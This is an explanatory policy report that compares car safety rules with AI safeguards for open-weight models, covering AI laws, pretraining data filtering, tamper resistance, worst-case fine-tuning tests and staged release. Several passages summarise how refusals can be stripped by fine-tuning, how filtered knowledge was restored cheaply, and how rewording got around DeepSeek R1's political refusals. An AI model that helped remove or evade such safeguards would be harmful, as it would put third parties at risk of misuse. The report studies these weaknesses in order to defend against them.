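NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, the US rule of 2007, reports that carmakers had put stability control on about 29% of the light vehicles they sold in the 2006 model year and planned to reach 71% by 2011. The rule required each large carmaker to equip 55% of the light vehicles it built in the year from September 2008, 75% the next year, 95% the year after and all of them from then on. NHTSA had proposed 30%, 60% and 90% for the first three years, but six carmakers' production plans convinced it that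 they could go faster.

The 100% figure is what the law required, not a count of sales. Mueller's overview says the feature reached all new models only in 2017, perhaps because some large pickups exceeded the rule's weight limit.

NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. It attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives, a little over a quarter, to the rule, which would raise the share of new vehicles with stability control from 71% to 100%. The rule's true contribution could be larger, because Congress had ordered a rule against rollovers in 2005 and carmakers may have already planned for it. It could also be smaller, because the share might have kept rising after 2011 without the rule. But NHTSA observed in 2024 that stability control and rear cameras had each reached only about 70% of vehicles while the government's ratings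 program covered them, which suggests that a legal requirement was needed to reach the rest.

The vehicles still without stability control were often the cheaper ones. Webb (2025) notes in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* that luxury models made it standard before other brands did. The system cost about $111 on a car that already had antilock brakes and $479 on one that didn't. The rule added an average of $58 per vehicle, because most vehicles would have had antilock brakes, stability control or both by 2011 anyway. It therefore added the most cost to basic models, which were the least likely to get stability control without it.

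Webb also compared crashes of 136 models before and after stability control became standard on them. The system cut the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover by 47.7%. This figure measures the effect of stability control in general, since Webb did not check whether each car met the legal minimum.

NHTSA set that minimum with a test in which a machine steers a car sharply one way and then the other at 50 mph, at steadily larger angles. One second after the steering wheel is straight again, the car must be turning at no more than 35% of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20%. A car that barely responded to its steering could easily meet these limits, so NHTSA also required the car to move sideways by a minimum distance.

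NHTSA had no reliable test for understeer, in which a car keeps going straight when the driver turns the wheel. Rather than wait years for one, it required equipment that could brake each of the four wheels separately. This ruled out simpler two-wheel braking systems, which prevented some crashes but could not correct understeer. AI regulators also lack good tests for some dangers, but they have no standard set of parts to require in the meantime.

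### Rear cameras

Reversing vehicles killed about 267 people a year in the United States, and nearly a third of the victims were children under five. In 2008 Congress ordered NHTSA to improve drivers' view behind their vehicles. The agency issued its rule in 2014, three years after Congress's deadline, and new light vehicles had to comply fully by May 2018. Drivers must be able to see an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the vehicle, which in practice requires a camera.

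A rear camera mainly protects other people, but many buyers wanted one anyway, probably because it makes parking easier. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), carmakers were on course to have cameras on 73% of new vehicles by 2018. If half of the recent growth was a response to the coming law, buyers' demand alone would have brought the share to 59%.

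On the higher estimate, the rule would eventually prevent 13 to 15 deaths a year, out of the 58 to 69 that cameras would prevent in total. It would cost $546 million to $620 million a year and bring measurable benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. NHTSA defended it partly by citing considerations that were hard to value in dollars, such as the special vulnerability of small children. A carmaker guided by profit would have had little reason to put cameras in the last quarter of its vehicles, and NHTSA might not have required them without the order from Congress.

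### The braking rule and its delay

Most new light vehicles already had automatic emergency braking when NHTSA required it in 2024, so the rule's main purpose was to make the systems better. Under the carmakers' pledge, a system could pass by slowing a car from 25 mph to 15 mph. The rule requires a car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph if the driver doesn't brake, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too gently. Stopping from 50 mph removes about six times as much kinetic energy as slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph (50² / (25² − 15²) ≈ 6.3).

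The car must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark, which the pledge didn't cover. According to NHTSA's announcement of the rule, the car must brake automatically at speeds of up to 90 mph when it is about to hit a vehicle and up to 45 mph when it is about to hit a pedestrian. The agency expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year.

In January 2025 the carmakers' trade group sued to block the rule, calling it "practically impossible with available technology", according to Carrier Management (2025). NHTSA had based the rule on its own tests, in which many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the car or pedestrian dummy in front of them, even at speeds above those in the agency's existing tests. But a legal standard is harder to meet than those results suggest, because every model has to pass every test. A more sensitive system may also brake when nothing is there,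 which can cause a rear-end crash.

NHTSA largely rejected the industry's request to reconsider FMVSS 127. In September 2025, under the Trump administration, it announced that it would propose a two-year delay and easier tests, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda*. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the lawsuit is on hold.

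On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to the trouble 2025 models still had avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The delay isn't final, despite that headline. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change.

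Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that the same government is hurrying to approve driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

If the 2025 models perform as NHTSA describes, carmakers may need more time for the hardest tests, but that doesn't explain why the easier ones should be delayed too. NHTSA phased in stability control over three years, and its first draft of the braking rule would have given carmakers an extra year for some of the pedestrian tests. If the standard saves 362 lives for each year's cars, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 700 more deaths over the lifetime of the cars built in those years. The actual number should be lower, because many of those cars will meet at least part of the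 standard anyway.

### Weaker cars for other countries

A safety law covers only the cars sold where it applies. In January 2014 Global NCAP, a British charity that supports crash-test programs worldwide, published tests of five small cars popular in India. All five received zero stars for protecting adults in a frontal crash at 64 km/h. One was the Volkswagen Polo, whose European version had earned five stars in 2009.

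| Volkswagen Polo sold in India | Stars for adult protection |
|---|---|
| Without airbags | 0 |
| With two front airbags | 4 |

The Polo's body held up well in the crash test, so Volkswagen had saved money mostly by leaving out the airbags. It stopped selling the version without them. India did not require a driver's airbag in every new car until July 2019, so Volkswagen made the change because of the published test. The law later required the remaining carmakers to add one.

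Latin America had similar problems. Nissan's Tsuru, a cheap sedan based on an old design, received zero stars from the region's crash-test program in 2013, but Nissan kept building it in Mexico until 2017. Brazil required front airbags and antilock brakes in all new cars from January 2014.

A strict law in one large market could improve an AI model everywhere if developers comply by training a safeguard into the model itself. Leaving the safeguard out of foreign copies would save a developer almost nothing and add the work of maintaining two versions, whereas a carmaker saves the price of the airbags on every car it sells without them. But if developers comply with a filter on their own servers, they can easily switch it on in one country and off in another.

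### AI laws and foreign open models

The table shows the main rules that could apply to followers as of December 2026. Several depend on training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duties | Penalty | Reach over foreign downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market | Document the model, respect copyright, summarize the training data | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Covers them, but exempts open-source models from much of the documentation |
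| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations, or that the European Commission designates | Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | The same | Covers them, without an open-source exemption |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; some duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No exemption, but many followers fall below the thresholds |
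| US federal access before release | Developers of leading models, voluntarily | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | None in the order itself | Little |
| China's rules on generative AI | Anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China | Control prohibited content, pass a security assessment, register | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension; fines under other laws | Authorities can block foreign services; the rules don't cover weights offered only abroad |

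Unlike the braking rule for cars, none of the EU and US AI rules in the table sets a minimum strength for safeguards. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce serious risks but largely leaves the method to them. California requires the largest developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves.

The thresholds can also miss efficient followers. A common estimate of training compute is

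6 × active parameters × training tokens

A follower that catches up using less computation may avoid duties that the pioneer has to meet. DeepSeek V3, which came close to GPT-4o in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters (the part of the model used on each piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text, each roughly three-quarters of an English word). Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer models use more, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

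#### The European Union

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to smaller followers with turnover below €500 million.

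To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer has to release the model under a license that lets people freely use, change and share it. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a systemic risk. Complying may then be harder for an open-weight developer than for a company that hosts its model, because the open-weight developer can't count on filters once people have downloaded the weights. It would have to show that the model is safe enough without filters.

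These duties mostly don't apply to people who alter an open model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its new provider if the change is significant, for example if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek V3, a third is about 10²⁴ calculations. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests would normally take far less.

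Regulators can more easily enforce rules against a foreign company that runs a service than against one that only releases weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the model's weights from Hugging Face. The Commission could ask platforms to remove a model, or act against European companies that build products on it, but it can't inspect every download as customs officers can inspect cars at a port.

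#### The United States

California's law took effect in January 2026. It does not exempt foreign companies, and Alibaba easily passes the revenue threshold, but smaller Chinese developers may fall below it. California would also struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business in the state. The maximum penalty is also small for a large developer. A company with $10 billion in revenue faces at most $1 million per violation in California, compared with up to $300 million under the EU's 3% rule.

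The federal government relies on a June 2026 executive order that asks developers for early access to their best models. The order rejects any licensing requirement, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

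These powers mostly affect American pioneers. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that Americans then download. If the government delays a US model by a month, a follower three or four months behind closes at least a quarter of the gap.

### Political content and dangerous abilities in China

China is a useful test of whether a law makes a safeguard carry over, because its rules are strict about one kind of output and cover another much less. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to prevent content that threatens state power, national unity or "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard for checking this, a company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also needs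 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

The standard advises companies to watch for uses such as writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for these abilities. China has also published voluntary guidance on severe risks. No Chinese law requires a developer to measure how well a model can help with a cyberattack before releasing it.

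Political control appears widely in Chinese models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between questions asked in Chinese and in English, so Chinese-language training data probably does not fully explain the difference between the models.

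The control also remains in downloaded copies of the model. In January 2025 the security company Promptfoo asked DeepSeek R1 1,360 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85%. Journalists at Wired compared DeepSeek's app with copies of R1 running elsewhere. The copies lacked the filter that deleted answers in the app, but they still avoided some subjects or repeated official positions. CAISI, which also ran downloaded copies, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as US models.

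Chinese law doesn't require political refusals in a model that someone runs in Texas, but developers include them anyway, probably because they train one model for every market and that model has to pass the assessment in China. Volkswagen did the opposite with the Polo in India, where it left out protection that the law didn't require.

Testing for dangerous abilities has spread much less. Few Chinese releases come with published safety results, and the law did not require Z.ai's extra tests of GLM-5.3 or Concordia's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

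| | Control of political content | Control of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required by Chinese law | Yes, with a 95% pass mark | No specific test |
| In downloaded models | Frequent refusals and slanted answers | Uneven refusals; little help against exploit development |
| Published tests before release | Companies must pass an assessment but rarely publish it | Rare |

The contrast is good evidence that law matters, but the two cases also differ in other ways. Political questions are easier to recognize than requests that could lead to an exploit, and a company that fails to control its model's political answers risks losing its whole business in China. Chinese developers have also improved refusals of openly malicious requests without a detailed rule on cyberattacks, so law isn't the only cause of progress.

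The law also does not guarantee that the safeguard is robust. Promptfoo found that simple changes in wording could get around R1's political refusals. A 95% pass mark on a company's own questions shows that a model refuses them when asked directly, but a determined user will try other ways of asking.

### Labels on AI-generated images

China and the EU both require developers to mark AI-generated images. China's rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require a visible label on content that could mislead the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find it.

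The EU divides the work differently, between providers, which make the AI system, and deployers, which use it (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Providers must mark images so that software can recognize them as AI-generated, and deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos of people, places or events. The duties began on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

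The best evidence on image generators comes from before either law applied. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used systems and found adequate watermarking in 19 of them (38%). Far fewer labeled deepfakes properly: 8% in one version of the paper and 18% in another. Many of the companies had already heard about the coming EU duty, but marking was still not normal practice with more than a year left before the duty applied.

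Marks also help little if platforms ignore them. In 2025 the news site Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on large social media platforms, and the platforms correctly labeled only about 30%. China's rules address this by giving platforms a duty of their own.

Companies have since shown more interest. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that over 180 organizations have signed a voluntary code on meeting the marking duties. Signing doesn't show that a company marks its images, and companies that already did so had the least reason to refuse.

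Marking and labelling rules are hardest to apply to downloadable image generators. The EU's marking duty has no open-source exemption, so a developer that publishes weights still has to provide for marking. China lets a company give a user an image without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility and the company keeps a record for at least six months. A company can meet those conditions only on its own service, because it doesn't know what people make with a downloaded copy.

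Researchers could now repeat the 2025 audit on the same 50 systems. If the EU law works, the share with adequate watermarking should rise well above 38%. Researchers could also run the downloadable systems on their own computers to see whether the watermark still appears when the developer isn't hosting the model.

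## Safeguards removed or switched off after release

A law can require a safety feature in every new car, but drivers may still switch it off. Their choice depends largely on how much the feature bothers them and who benefits from it. Developers of open-weight models face a harder version of this problem because anyone can alter the model itself.

### Features that drivers switch off

In 2023 researchers checked over 2,000 cars brought to the dealerships of six carmakers. Mueller reports that 93% had automatic emergency braking switched on. Among cars with a lane departure system that could only warn the driver, 57% had the warning on. A lane warning can go off whenever a driver changes lanes without signaling, while automatic braking doesn't activate on most trips.

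Drivers leave less annoying systems on more often. In a similar study from 2016, drivers were more likely to leave a lane warning on if it vibrated than if it beeped. In the 2023 study, 87% of the cars that could also steer back into their lane had at least the warning on. These figures may overstate use in older cars, whose owners visit dealers less often.

### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s most Americans had seat belts in their cars but didn't wear them. The US government therefore required most 1974-model cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Roadside observers found belts in use in 59% of the 1974 cars, compared with 28% of the 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light.

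The interlock roughly doubled belt use, yet about four in ten drivers had found a way around it. It also infuriated the public. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep a car from starting. In October 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring interlocks, or any warning buzzer longer than eight seconds. Congress lifted the buzzer limit in 2012.

Laws aimed at drivers worked better. In 1984, when about 14% of Americans wore seat belts, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them. Most other states followed, and by 1987 belt use had risen to about 42%. It is now around 91%, though publicity campaigns and changing habits also contributed. Police can enforce these laws because they can see through a car window whether a driver is wearing a belt, but nobody can see what a person does with a downloaded AI model at home.

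### Bans on removing equipment

The 1974 act that ended the interlock also banned carmakers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment that a federal safety standard requires. Congress later extended the ban to rental companies. Owners may still disable the equipment in their own cars unless a state law forbids it. The ban works reasonably well for equipment like airbags, because few owners want to remove them and most would need a garage to do it.

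Emission controls on diesel pickups are harder to keep in place, because removing them can give the owner more power, better fuel economy and fewer repairs, while other people breathe the exhaust. The Clean Air Act is stricter than the safety law, since it covers owners as well as businesses and bans selling parts meant to defeat the controls. Even so, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that owners and garages had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, roughly 15% of the trucks built with them.

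The agency compared the extra pollution to adding more than 9 million unaltered trucks to the road, or about 16 for each altered one. A small share of owners can therefore undo much of the benefit of a safeguard that protects other people. An AI model's refusal to help with an attack resembles an emission control more than an airbag, because the person who can remove it gains from doing so.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

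People can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and the download doesn't include the filters that run on the developer's servers. Developers who want lasting protection have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch that differed mainly in whether their data included certain biology texts. Their filter first searched each document for terms common in writing about dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review, and a small AI classifier judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term search, about 8% of the main training data, including many harmless texts.

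The researchers tested the models on biology questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. In the harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is harmless but can weaken trained refusals, did not restore the knowledge either.

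*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for ten thousand steps would cost less than $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the text is the main obstacle, since the biology dataset and tests they used were part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble. The protection therefore depends mostly on how scarce the missing information is.

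Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viral proteins but about as well on other proteins. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because unfiltered models gained more from added size than filtered ones did. But restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The researchers did not test Evo 2, but it relies on the same kind of safeguard and may have the same weakness.

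### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models answered the biology questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. This is less dangerous if users have to find the passage first, because they could also read it themselves, than if the model can search for documents and combine what it finds better than the user could.

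Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it, but a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost any large collection of human writing.

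Removing only some of the data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but no such reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. A model trained on 50 documents containing a fact, instead of 100, will probably still learn it.

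It is also hard to decide what to remove when risky knowledge has good uses too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual pieces of text instead of whole documents. They argue that a developer could later add useful but risky knowledge back fairly efficiently, but that this would be expensive for an attacker. A developer could then sell the fuller version to vetted customers. The $80 result for protein models suggests the attacker's cost may not stay high in every field.

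### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI applied the same idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by cutting back its hacking data. Constantin gives the results from the company's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

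The cuts doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. Without them, its success rate would have been 57.2 percentage points higher than K3's. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its previous one.

The company's narrower stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own assessment it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher.

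K3.1 Pro scores close to Claude Opus 5.5 on coding, which suggests that the cuts removed little useful ability. A fair test would compare the released model with the uncut version on ordinary programming and defensive security work.

It's also unclear how long the cuts will last. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so K3.1 Pro probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were never trained on the removed texts. Outside testers could check whether Moonshot's cuts hold up as well as that filtering did.

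### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers try to protect a finished model against attempts to restore dangerous abilities. In one common approach, the developer repeatedly simulates such an attempt, then adjusts the model so that the same attempt would work less well. The developer also trains the model on other examples to preserve its ordinary skills.

Attempts to make safeguards resist removal by further training have mostly failed so far. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that developers often say their defenses withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that each developer trains against a narrow set of attacks, and outsiders try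 different ones. Carmakers did something similar when they strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested.

The methods that resist tampering for longer tend to leave the model much less capable, with less general knowledge and less fluent writing. A developer competing on performance will be reluctant to accept that. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025. They found some mention of selecting data for safety in six, but no mention of training against tampering in any. Developers may use a method without reporting it, but the lack of any mention is consistent with the methods' poor results.

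Combining methods helps somewhat. *Deep Ignorance* found that one protection added after training made a filtered model much worse at using dangerous passages the researchers supplied, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

A newer idea is to train a model to store its dangerous knowledge in a separate part of its weights, which the developer can remove before release. A single training run would then produce a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have shown the method only at small scale.

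### Testing the worst case before release

If a safeguard may not survive after release, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without it. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then made private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as capable in biology or hacking as the team could make them.

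Even these altered versions of gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On four external biology tests, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model did not reach the High level.

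This kind of test doesn't reduce what the released model can do, but it is expensive, and a small developer can't easily imitate an attacker with a budget of millions. Of the ten language model families that Casper and colleagues examined, only gpt-oss came with a published test of this kind.

The result could also become outdated if attackers find better methods after the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Nor is OpenAI's finding evidence that the open models of late 2026 are safe, because the best of them are much stronger than gpt-oss.

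Comparing each new model only with existing open ones can also let dangerous capabilities grow in small steps. Suppose each developer accepts a model that scores up to 3 points above the strongest one available on a test of some dangerous capability. After ten such releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher, although each developer could say it had added little. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also review the total increase over time.

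### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can host a model before publishing its weights. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service 12 days before the planned release date for its weights.

During the hosted period, a developer can watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards and give defenders a head start, though maintainers may need longer than two weeks to fix serious software flaws. The delay doesn't make the model less capable. A staged release is most useful if the developer is willing to cancel the last stage.

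Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, propose sorting models into three zones. A developer would publish the weights of a green-zone model, restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues want open models to enter the stricter zones at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because the developer can't add protections after release. The developer would still choose the zone using its overall judgment, so a company could put its own model in the zone it prefers.

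Withholding the weights is the most reliable protection, as long as nobody steals them. It also limits users the most, because they cannot study the model closely, adapt it or run it on private data. Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have called it one of the strongest safeguards available, but have not said when it should be used.

Researchers have looked for options between open and closed release, and Casper and colleagues describe the limits of three. Keeping part of the model on the developer's server makes it slower, and attackers may be able to rebuild the hidden part. Tying the model to approved hardware requires special equipment. Running it in encrypted form works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion.

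### Duties for hosts, sharing sites and modifiers

General AI laws place most duties on the original developer, who has little control over a model after releasing it openly. Governments could also impose duties on the businesses that handle the model next, as US law does with garages and car dealers.

| Business | Possible duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that host open models | Filter requests, check accounts and watch for misuse | Customers can run the model themselves |
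| Model-sharing sites | Remove copies altered for harmful use and keep warnings attached | Too many uploads to test, and copies move to other sites |
| Firms that modify models | Repeat the safety tests and report what changed | Anonymous modifiers can ignore the rule |

Hosts are the easiest to regulate. They have customers, bank accounts and control over their servers, and most people need a host to run the largest open models because few own the hardware. Requiring hosts to filter would restore much of the protection that a model loses when someone other than its developer runs it. It would also keep careful hosts from losing customers to careless ones, at least within one country.

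Sharing sites could reach more people but would struggle to check every upload. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tracing which model each upload came from would take millions of comparisons with current methods. A site could more realistically check the most downloaded models and those advertised as lacking safeguards.

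Firms that modify a model may weaken its refusals without knowing it. A hospital that adapts a model to its records, for example, would notice the change only if someone tested the model again. The EU's rules for firms that modify models mostly don't cover changes this small.

A ban on businesses removing safeguards, modeled on the car law, would leave a larger gap in AI than it does with cars. An owner who disables an airbag changes only one car, while an individual with the right skills can alter a model and upload it for thousands of people who couldn't have altered it themselves. Duties on sharing sites therefore matter more than duties on the people who modify models. License terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the license prohibited it.

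### Objections from supporters of open release

Supporters of open models object that such measures would sacrifice benefits to prevent harms that may be small. Tse and colleagues list many of these benefits. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also keep a few companies from controlling who may use the technology. Restricting a model that adds little to what criminals can already do mainly hurts everyone else.

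Defenders also need these models, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. But Zhang questions whether wide access favors defense, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. Early polling of experts suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

Another objection, raised in the paper *Position* (2026), is that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship, because data filtering can remove historical events or political views as well as dangerous biology. Since filtered knowledge is hard to restore, political censorship by filtering could be harder to undo than the refusals now common in Chinese models. A developer could partly answer this objection by publishing which subjects it filtered and letting outsiders test whether it filtered any others, without publishing the removed texts.

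These objections are stronger for hacking than for biology. Many security workers need to understand exploits, so filtering out that knowledge would make a model less useful to them. Far fewer people need a model that can help make a pathogen more dangerous, and most of them work in institutions that could apply for vetted access. Filtering a narrow part of biology therefore seems worthwhile even if it only delays attackers, as long as developers keep ordinary biology and medicine in the training data. For hacking, worst-case tests and a longer hosted period seem a better place to start.

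## How one unprotected model affects everyone's safeguards

Some followers never build a strong safeguard, and people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. How far this undermines other companies' safeguards depends on the kind of harm. Two formulas show the difference.

### Harm that falls in proportion

Suppose a safety feature prevents a share e of the harm in each car that has it, and a share f of cars have it. If H₀ is the harm without the feature, the remaining harm is

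H = H₀ × (1 − e × f)

Automatic braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, so e is about 0.5. When 95% of cars have it, these crashes fall to 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525 of their old level. Equipping the last 5% would lower that only to 0.5, so a few cars without it have little effect on the total. The formula assumes that people drive cars with and without the feature equally far and equally safely.

Agent hijacking follows roughly the same formula. If a defense stops 80% of hijackings and 60% of the agents in use have it, successful hijackings fall to 52% of their old level. A company with a protected agent benefits even if its competitors' agents remain easy to hijack. The formula also applies to harmful mistakes, such as wrong medical advice from a chatbot, because each user depends mainly on the model they chose.

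The analogy is less exact for agents than for cars. An attacker who fails against one company's agent can try another's, so the first company's defense will divert some attacks instead of stopping them. Many agents may also share a weakness. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many products, one flaw can cause failures in all those products.

### Harm that depends on the most useful model

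Someone planning a cyberattack can choose among the available models. Let c be a model's capability for the attack and s the strength of its safeguards, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The model then offers the attacker c × (1 − s), and the attacker picks the model for which this is largest:

help available = the largest value of c × (1 − s)

Suppose the pioneer's model has a capability of 1 and safeguards that keep 95% of it from being misused, while a follower's model has a capability of 0.7 and no safeguards. The capability available for misuse is then 0.05 from the pioneer's model and 0.7 from the follower's.

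| Situation | Pioneer's model offers | Follower's model offers | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pioneer strengthens its safeguards to 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Follower adds safeguards of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Follower matches the pioneer's 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| Pioneer removes its safeguards | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Strengthening the pioneer's safeguards does not change how much help this attacker can get, while even a mediocre safeguard on the follower's model halves it. But if the follower publishes its weights and attackers can remove the safeguard, the help available returns to 0.7.

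The two formulas can give very different results for the same market. Suppose there are 20 equally capable models with equal numbers of users, and 19 have safeguards of 0.95 while one has none. Under the first formula, harm falls by about 90%. Under the second, it doesn't fall at all, because an attacker who is free to choose can use the unprotected model, which is just as capable as the others.

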